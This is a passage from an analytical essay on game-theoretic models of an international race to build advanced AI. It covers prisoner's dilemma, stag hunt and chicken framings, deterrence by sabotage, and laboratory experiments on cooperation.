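The laggard gambles whenever *e* is above 0.25 if *w* is 30%, but only when *e* is above 0.67 if *w* is 5%. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that dreads defeat and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If that laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can then compete with a system it understands better. But if a laggard is too weak to gamble, or doesn't mind losing much, the danger rises when it catches up, because it then starts to compete. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues consider only the least risky one, so these results are best cases.

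Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one example with *e* at 0.3, each attempt to deploy the most powerful available system carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state tries to deploy it before the technology is mature. If the risk is below about 17%, both try, whether they are ahead, behind or level. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. Further improvements would make the race safer again, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful systems.

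The leader might also share knowledge with the laggard in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. Only the laggard restrains itself, and the leader still reaches the decisive technology first. Both benefit from fewer accidents, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research.

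When the final prize is large and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example the laggard is one, two or three discoveries behind:

- At one, it would sooner race, because it might well overtake the leader.
- At two, both sides keep the deal.
- At three, the leader would sooner keep its discoveries and take its chances in a race it will probably win.

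A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal if ordinary advances are worth little. When those advances are worth a lot, no gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size for a deal.

Sharing knowledge would work better than paying cash. A laggard that took money and stopped research would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

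Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. But those states gave up the chance to build a weapon that several others already had and that had not let any one country dominate the rest. China would have to let the United States have the first transformative system, and so accept the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

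### Threatening to race for ever

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, each state could keep the other from racing by threatening to race permanently if the other ever did, provided that neither knew which round was the last. The general result, called the folk theorem, also requires players to care enough about the future. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game. A state that cheats just before AGI arrives may win before its rival can respond.

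In the repeated model, each round has a fixed chance *k* of passing without AGI. If AGI arrives, the states get the payoffs of the one-shot game (R, T, P or S). If it doesn't, they get smaller returns from ordinary progress and play again.

Leave the ordinary returns aside at first. A state that keeps restraining gets R whenever AGI arrives. A state that cheats gets T if AGI arrives in that same round. If it doesn't, the rival starts racing too and the cheater ends up with P. Restraint lasts if

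R ≥ (1 − *k*)T + *k*P, or *k* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the earlier illustrative numbers for the RAND model and a shared cost of 10, T is 66, R is 60 and P is 50, so the threshold is 6/16, or 37.5%. The threat can therefore keep two states from racing even though racing would be dominant in a single round.

A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that AGI arrives. If each side can detect cheating within six months, *k* is 74% and the threat deters it, but if detection takes two years, *k* falls to 29% and the threat fails. With these numbers, an inspection system would have to find a secret programme within about 19 months for the threat to work.

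The model treats *k* as constant, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. In practice, AGI may become more likely from one year to the next. If both governments could foresee the round in which *k* would drop below the threshold and stay there, restraint would fail in that round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one, just as in a game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date would make the agreement more stable. The model also assumes that racing doesn't bring AGI any sooner. If it did, a government that cheated would have a better chance of reaching AGI before the punishment began.

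Ordinary returns can strengthen the threat or undermine it. Let *r* be a state's return in a round without AGI when both restrain, *t* its return when it races alone, and *p* its return when both race. The full condition is

R + *kr*/(1 − *k*) ≥ (1 − *k*)T + *kt* + *k*P + *k*²*p*/(1 − *k*).

The next table compares the total payoffs from keeping the agreement and from cheating. The last column covers the case where racing has a higher payoff in the meantime, with *r* = 2, *t* = 4 and *p* = 3.

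| Chance that a round passes without AGI (*k*) | No ordinary returns: keep or cheat | Racing earns more: keep or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 or 61.2 | 60.9 or 62.8 |
| 50% | 60 or 58 | 62 or 61.5 |
| 90% | 60 or 51.6 | 78 or 79.5 |

Without ordinary returns, restraint becomes easier the further off AGI is. When racing earns more in the meantime, restraint holds at 50% but fails at 90%, because the states expect nine more rounds before AGI and lose some income in each. At 95% they expect 19, and the game becomes deadlock because a joint race brings 107 in total and joint restraint only 98. A long wait therefore favours an agreement only if slower development doesn't cost the two countries much income. If safer systems sold better than rushed ones, so that *r* was higher than *p*, a long wait would make the agreement stronger.

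### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

In the models that derive the game from risk and reward, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the disaster is bad enough. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that in a race already under way, the severity of the disaster doesn't change the point at which a state deploys its system.

Suppose a working AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. It works with probability *π*, and deployment costs *I*. If it fails, both states lose *D* (here a positive number). The two payoffs are:

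- Deploy first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out. A state does better by deploying first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*.

If *V* is 100, *π* is 80%, *I* is 8 and *D* is 500, deploying first is worth −28 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If *D* is 1,000, the payoffs are −128 and −200, so deploying first is better by 72 in both cases.

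With these numbers, a state deploys if *V* is above 10. But deployment is worth more than leaving the technology alone only if *V* is above 135 when *D* is 500, or above 260 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 10 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse. The states still deploy whenever *V* is above 10, but racing leaves them worse off at more values of *V*.

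Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first avoids the war, so waiting is worth about 0 rather than −100. It would strike only if the gain exceeded the same 135 or 260, and the prospect of a worse war would deter it.

In RAND's one-shot model, the shared cost also cancels in the comparison between P and S, where the rival has already accelerated. It matters only in the comparison between T and R, where the rival is holding back. Tan omits that second comparison, arguing that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. The two models therefore imply the same choice against a racing rival, but only RAND's still allows for joint restraint.

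The cancellation also requires the rival's system to be exactly as dangerous as the state's own. If the two differ, the advantage of deploying first becomes

*πV* − *I* + *D*(*π* − *π*′),

where *π*′ is the chance that the rival's system works. The table keeps *π* at 80% and varies *π*′.

| Chance that the rival's system works (*π*′) | Advantage of deploying first, *D* = 500 | Advantage of deploying first, *D* = 1,000 |
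|---|---|---|
| 70% | 122 | 172 |
| 80% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 22 | −28 |

In the top row, the state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, so it has more reason to hurry when the potential disaster is worse. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and quotes the heads of several AI companies who reason this way. Both sides can hold this belief, though they can't both be right. In the bottom row, the rival's system would be safer, perhaps because the rival will deploy later and have more time to test it. If the potential disaster is bad enough, the state then waits, even though it loses the race by doing so.

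The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether one state's waiting lowers the danger to both. In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, a state that takes more care makes the outcome safer if it wins, so states take more care when a disaster would be worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that expected safety never falls as the average harm from a disaster rises. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win with a safe system. In Tan's main case, waiting doesn't lower the danger, because someone else takes the same risk instead.

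Which assumption is right depends largely on how far behind the rival is. Tan also assumes that systems become safer with more research time. A leader that waits gains up to two years of safety research if the rival is two years behind, but at most two months if the rival is two months behind. A unilateral pause therefore achieves little in a close race, and the danger falls much further if both sides wait. This favors an agreement, but Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would last, because it would not change the payoffs.

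Monitoring helps in this model while it shows that the rival is far from ready, because the leader can then be careful. It can set off a sprint near the end, when a state sees that its rival is about to finish. A limited accident, or "warning shot", doesn't help if it only convinces both governments that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. It could help by lowering their estimate of *π*, the chance of success, but in the example they would stop only if that estimate fell below 8%.

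Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is for a state to post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. To have its full effect, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. The second is for the winner to promise to share the prize. With *D* at 500, the loser's share would have to be about 48%. The promise would also have to bind a state that had just become dominant, the same difficulty that Patell and Guest found with pledges of restraint.

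### More than two racers

A two-player model treats each country as a single developer, though several companies in each are building advanced AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model any number of firms, each of which divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, total spending on speed rises and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

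When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' university news page, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan reasons the same way, but in this model a firm's caution does affect the others. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

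Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many firms, but less likely when there are few, because the firms then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with only a few developers.

These results apply only partly to governments. The US government could reduce the number of American racers by merging or regulating laboratories, but it has no such power over Chinese ones. A second country also adds resources to the race, whereas splitting one industry into more firms does not. The finding about commitment may transfer better, since it requires only that the rival can see the slower pace and believes it will last.

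## Chicken, threats and sabotage

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that commits to a slower pace leads its rivals to slow down too. In chicken, the same commitment would encourage a rival to race, because the rival could then win without the danger of both sides racing. Each side therefore wants to seem unwilling to give way.

### When losing is better than a joint race

Chicken fits the AI contest if both governments believe that an uncontested lead is worth the danger of building the technology (T > R) and that a joint race would be worse than letting the other side win (S > P). Few people who write about the AI race hold the second belief. It makes most sense if a state could live with defeat and if competition makes the technology much more dangerous.

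Few writers call the contest chicken, and most of those who mention the game, like Babic and Wong, set it aside. But some arguments made for other purposes support the second belief, that defeat is better than a joint race. Two appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, since nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If so, even a winner with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed loser. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as systems improve. Neither author concludes that defeat is better than a joint race, but someone who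 accepts both arguments might.

A lagging state might also conclude that it can't catch up and that the leader won't slow down while being chased. Its own efforts would then only reduce the time the leader has to make its system safe. If the laggard would rather live under the leader's dominance than risk an uncontrolled AI, it does better to stop visibly. The leader might then slow down too, because it no longer fears pursuit, whereas in chicken a player has no reason to yield once its rival has.

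Many advocates of racing think defeat would be too terrible for any of this to apply. A Lawfare essay that rejects racing summarises their view as a warning that the losing nation would be dominated at best and destroyed at worst. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

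Which game the two states are in can depend on how bad losing would be. In the earlier chicken example, winning was worth 10 and disaster −100, and the risk of disaster was 5% with one racer and 20% with two. With those figures, the game is chicken only if losing is worth more than −20. If losing is worth −50, a state would yield only if a joint race carried a risk of disaster above about 41%. A state that considers losing as bad as disaster would never yield, because racing gives it some chance of winning.

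If catastrophe lowers payoffs at all, the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* can't produce a game of chicken, because under its formulas any state that would pause against a racing rival would also pause against a restrained one.

### Commitment, recklessness and shared risk

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. The table shows what happens in each game if one state makes an irreversible choice and its rival sees it before responding.

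| Game | Best first move | Rival's best reply | Payoffs (first mover, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt (Matrix 2)** | Restrain | Restrain | 3, 3 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma (Matrix 1)** | Race | Race | 1, 1 |
| **Chicken (Matrix 3)** | Race | Restrain | 3, 1 |

Moving first helps both sides in a stag hunt and neither in a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, it helps the side that moves first and hurts the other, so each wants to commit first.

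A commitment works only if the rival sees it in time and believes that the state can't reverse it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if the country is attacked, but delays announcing it and so deters nobody. Large investments in AI are visible but easier to reverse. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba could redirect much of that money to ordinary AI services, so the announcement didn't make a race unavoidable. A government might bind itself more tightly by leaving the pace of development to private companies that it had no legal power to stop.

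A state can also gain by appearing reckless. A driver who seems drunk may frighten a sober opponent into swerving. In an AI contest, a government could do the same by insisting that the danger of losing control of AI is imaginary. A rival that believed the government meant this would expect it to race whatever happened, and would yield. A government playing chicken therefore has a reason to play down its fears in public, whereas one in a stag hunt has a reason to reveal them. This makes public dismissals of AI risk weak evidence of what a government privately believes.

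Schelling also described threats that neither side fully controls. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagined climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. None would jump, but one could frighten the others by moving closer to the edge, where anyone might slip. States in a crisis can likewise take steps that each add a little to the danger until one side gives way.

Suppose two states are already racing. Winning is worth 10, yielding is worth −10 and a disaster is worth −100, and the winner's system is safe once the other state has yielded. A state should take another step that carries a 2% risk of disaster if it sees at least a 9% chance that its rival will then yield. If the step carries a 10% risk, that chance must be at least 50%. Above a risk of about 18.2%, a state should yield at once, even if it is certain that its rival is about to yield.

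But ten steps of 2% each add up to a risk of 18.3%. Two governments can take steps that each seem reasonable and still run a total risk that neither would accept all at once. In AI development, the steps might be shortening safety tests or letting AI systems do more AI research with less supervision. The governments would also have to judge the danger of each step without having seen a superintelligence before.

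### How reassurance can invite a race

In a 1971 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder used the prisoner's dilemma to model the security dilemma and chicken to model crises in which each side tries to make the other back down. A state has to make its intentions credible in both games, to gain the rival's trust in a prisoner's dilemma and to make the rival afraid in chicken.

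A crisis resembles chicken only if each side would rather back down than fight. If a rival considers surrender worse than war, a threat to fight doesn't make it yield and may confirm its belief that it has to fight.

The stag hunt and chicken require opposite kinds of diplomacy. Suppose American promises and inspections raise China's confidence in American restraint from 40% to 60%. The table shows China's average payoffs before and after.

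| Game | 40% confidence: restrain or race | 60% confidence: restrain or race | Effect of reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt (Matrix 2)** | 1.2 or 1.4 | 1.8 or 1.6 | China switches to restraint |
| **Chicken (Matrix 3)** | 1.4 or 1.2 | 1.6 or 1.8 | China switches to racing |

If the United States then keeps its word, its payoff is 3 in the stag hunt and 1 in chicken. In chicken, it would have been better off if China had kept doubting that promise, since both would then have held back and received 2 each.

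The United States could promise to show restraint only as long as China does. In a stag hunt, its threat to race if China races is credible, because racing is its best reply. In chicken, carrying out the same threat would reduce the American payoff from 1 to 0, so China might not believe it. A long relationship could give the United States a reason to accept that loss once to protect its reputation, but only if it expected to survive the joint race.

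Two states in chicken could also agree on which of them will race. If they toss a fair coin and only the winner races, each gets 2 on average under the payoffs in Matrix 3, the same as from joint restraint. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement after the toss, because the loser gets 1 by yielding and 0 by racing. They wouldn't need a coin if both expected the country already ahead to continue and the other to yield. But that would leave China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse unless it receives something valuable in return.

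### Sabotage as a third choice

In the games described so far, a state that sees its rival racing can only race too or let the rival win. Hendrycks and colleagues add a third choice, disabling the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each state knows that if it tries to build an AI that would let it dominate, a rival will sabotage the project. A rival has reason to attack whether it expects the project to succeed or to escape control, since either could threaten its survival.

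The attacks they describe increase in severity:

- Spies collect information about a project from staff messages, devices and buildings.
- Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy those facilities.
- The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

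Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting it. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

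To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that the two governments make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last proposal resembles the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. They also recommend that governments distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps by using AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets. They intend the standoff to be temporary, and expect the threat of sabotage to give both sides a reason to accept verification.

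In the payoff matrix, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 3, joint restraint 2 and a ruined project 0. Racing alone is then no better than joint restraint if sabotage has at least a one-in-three chance of succeeding. If racing alone is worth 20 because the winner would dominate the world, the chance must be at least 90%.

### Stable restraint or a contest of nerve

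The threat of sabotage produces stable restraint only if each government would carry it out. Suppose a rival's victory is worth −10 to a state, a successful attack returns both sides to 0, and a war is worth −100. If an attack has a 60% chance of working, the state should attack only if it thinks the risk of war is below about 6%. If the rival's victory is worth −50 instead, the state should attack if it thinks the risk is below 37.5%.

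A government that dreads defeat is less likely to yield in a race and more likely to carry out a threat of sabotage. If both governments dread defeat and each knows that the other does, both may be afraid to start an AI project. If a government would rather accept defeat than risk war, its threat of sabotage is a bluff, and its rival may call it. The two governments are then playing chicken over the attack, even if the race itself was a different game. After an attack, the victim faces a similar choice between retaliating and giving up its project.

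Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks the threat is not credible. He first criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could carry out the necessary attack without using nuclear weapons. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience instead. These would help if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but in chicken the assurance could encourage the rival to press on.

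Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that either country would fight a nuclear power to stop computer research that looked harmless. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. But they think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might therefore seem unwilling to attack until late in the race, and its rival could take that as permission to continue.

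In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. His main objection concerns the red line, the point at which a project should provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which he thinks would take months and so leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks the process could move too fast for that, and that a rival could approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. A foreign government would also struggle to judge a system's abilities from outside, particularly since developers can improve it after its main training ends.

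Inspections could help, but Abecassis argues that the plan to get them by threatening sabotage is circular. The threat depends on seeing when a rival crosses the line, which may require the inspections the threat is meant to secure. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until its rival opened its laboratories, but this would be coercion on a much larger scale.

Abecassis also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and an attack might reach only some of the chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both sides' projects slowed but continued. He acknowledges that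 these exercises are a small sample. If delay is not enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world, the other side has to threaten wider punishment, which raises the risk of war. However, a risk-averse government might give up a project even if its expected gain was positive.

Abecassis and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that governments may lack the foresight to consider aggressive action in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, because they too would suffer from a loss of control. This is a good answer to the charge that governments won't notice or care, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work, or that a government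 willing to attack could convince its rival of its willingness beforehand.

Secret sabotage also conflicts with the aim of deterrence. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so an attacker can hide damage among ordinary faults. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but a victim that mistakes sabotage for a fault doesn't learn that racing provokes attacks. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that secrecy also hinders a state that wants to deter sabotage, because it can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify.

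Fear of being attacked first could also unsettle the standoff. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a model of nuclear attack in which each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one strikes, the attacker gets −2, because the victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. This is a stag hunt in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. If a first strike couldn't weaken the victim's response at all, holding back would be best whatever the other side did. Sabotage of data centres might be closer to this safer case, since the victim would still have its missiles and most of its hackers. Sabotage would be less safe if advanced AI could block retaliation, because each side would then want to attack before the other had such a system.

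Abecassis would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But both countries would have to give up or postpone some benefits of advanced AI, so they would need to value joint restraint more than under the original plan.

### Sabotage in Root's models

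Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to discourage dangerous projects. In Root's single-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides carry out sabotage in equilibrium. Each side gains from sabotaging the other, so a promise to stop would need enforcement.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike does the same. Waiting becomes more dangerous if a rival might soon have a weapon that makes it safe from attack.

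Repetition also makes Root's contest less stable, whereas in the repeated games described earlier the threat of future punishment could sustain restraint. If sabotage sets a rival back permanently, that rival may be too weak to punish the attacker later. Repetition then offers further chances to gain an advantage, and both sides have a reason to strike early.

Cooperation becomes possible again when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous technology to others. To see how this could happen, let "race" in Matrix 1 stand for sabotage and "restrain" for cooperation. Suppose sabotage by either country adds to the risk of a disaster in which each country would lose 20 points. Before counting that risk, a country that sabotages alone gets one point more than it would from joint cooperation, so the game remains a prisoner's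 dilemma while the added risk is below 5%. If each year of hostility raises the added annual risk by two percentage points, it reaches 6% in the third year. A country that sabotages alone then expects 1.8 points, less than the 2 from joint cooperation, and the game has become a stag hunt.

Each country would still want to sabotage the other if it expected to be sabotaged itself. In the example, a country should cooperate in the third year only if it is at least 83% confident that the other will too, and few governments would be that confident after two years of sabotage.

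## Experiments with people and with language models

In the last example, two countries that would both gain from cooperation are too suspicious to try it. That conclusion assumes that each country chooses the best option given its payoffs and beliefs. Experiments can test whether people choose this way. But the experimenter sets the payoffs and explains them to everyone, so the results show how people behave in a known game and can't show which game the United States and China are in.

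### A laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the closest test so far. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was furthest ahead when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

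Players also earned a few points each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. If Unsafe counts as racing, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, so a single round is a deadlock.

The risk of a setback could make safety worthwhile. A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, and only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

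The next table reduces the race to a single choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. The payoffs come from the paper's formulas for an average race of nine rounds, and the last column gives the share of people's choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
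| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, threshold 3% | 56% |

Mutual safety leaves players better off than mutual danger only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Between about 13% and 51%, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, but none of the three groups played at a risk in that range. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, the game that most writers see in the AI contest.

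Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. By the calculation above, a player at 60% should be 68% confident in a rival before playing Safe throughout, while a player at 90% needs hardly any confidence. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but these attitudes did not predict it.

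The group with a 10% maximum did play Unsafe more often, but this comparison is less reliable. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe play was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes.

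The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because players could respond to each other during the race. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, and the other chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. The second player wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the second player expects about 99 points instead of the 59 from mutual safety. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move.

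The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. In one regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the kind of regression the researchers had preregistered, however, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

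The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After both chose Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. These are all associations, because each player's moves also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

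People who copy an opponent's last move might be punishing it, protecting themselves or following an example, so copying doesn't show which game they thought they were playing. It suggests, though, that a visible burst of racing by one side makes the other more likely to race, even when the rules and the danger haven't changed.

In this experiment, a setback also harmed only the winner, who lost their earnings, whereas most formal models of the AI race assume that a disaster hurts both states. People might be more cautious if their recklessness could ruin someone else, or less cautious if they expected the other player to ruin them anyway.

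### How often people reach the better outcome in a stag hunt

Russell Cooper and colleagues ran an early test in 1992, which Charness summarises. Each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. A player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other did, so cooperation made sense only for someone at least 80% confident that the other player would cooperate. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair achieved mutual cooperation.

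Later results vary much more. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data on 970 people from eight stag hunt experiments, including Cooper's. In games where the belief threshold was above 50%, some sessions had full cooperation by the eighth round and others had none.

They then ran their own experiment, in which people played 16 stag hunts at once against a new partner each round. The table shows how often people cooperated in six of these games.

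| Belief threshold | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 44% | 63% | 57% |
| 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

Practice strengthened the link between a low threshold and cooperation. In the first round, 40% of players cooperated even in the game where cooperating made sense only if they were at least 91% sure the other player would too. Two governments would face a race to superintelligence without practice rounds, so the first-round results are probably the better guide to how closely they would follow the theory.

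Results for the same game also varied widely between groups. In the game with the 44% threshold, one session ended with more than 90% of people cooperating, while in another, cooperation fell below 20%. People cooperated more when they played one game at a time than when they played 16 together. Attitudes to risk again made little difference. In some sessions the researchers paid people in chances to win a fixed prize, which was meant to make them indifferent to risk, and behaviour hardly changed.

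People's choices depend on more than the threshold. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all had a threshold of 80% but differed in how much a player gained from choosing the better reply. When this gain was larger, people were more likely to settle on the safe action. But a later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that the size of the gain had no effect once the relative riskiness of the two actions stayed constant. Changing the riskiness, meaning how widely an action's payoffs vary with the other player's choice, had a large effect.

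Adding players makes cooperation harder. Charness cites a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which small groups with fixed members settled on the best outcome and large groups did not. This matters for AI if the real players are a dozen companies rather than two governments.

### What promises achieve

Charness tested Aumann's argument that a self-serving promise carries no information. Students in Barcelona played stag hunts with thresholds between 67% and 88%. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent the other a written note stating the sender's intended action. In others, the sender had to choose an action before writing the note. Further sessions used a prisoner's dilemma.

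| Game and order of events | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 79% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, senders who made a promise before acting were usually honest, and listeners usually believed them. The results fit Aumann's argument better when the sender acted before sending the message. Of the six groups that played in this order, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating and two remained mixed. On the most cautious statistical test, their results did not differ significantly from those of groups that exchanged no messages.

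In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 senders promised to cooperate and only seven kept their word. Listeners rarely believed them. But senders made this promise almost as often as in the stag hunt, so a listener who didn't know the payoffs could have learned little from the promise about which game they were playing.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages in a stag hunt where Aumann's objection applied. Charness reports that their players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% in games without messages. When Charness ran the same game with a handwritten note from one player, 84% of pairs cooperated. The difference might come from the one-way message, the handwriting or the students who took part. In Cooper's game, the objection didn't apply because a player taking the safe action had no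 reason to mislead the other. Joint cooperation there rose from zero to 53% when one player sent messages and to 90% when both did.

Talk therefore seems to help people in a stag hunt more than a strict reading of Aumann would suggest. But these students had only a few hundred pesetas at stake, and most of them told the truth. Governments that expect a rival to lie about its weapons programmes would probably trust its promises less.

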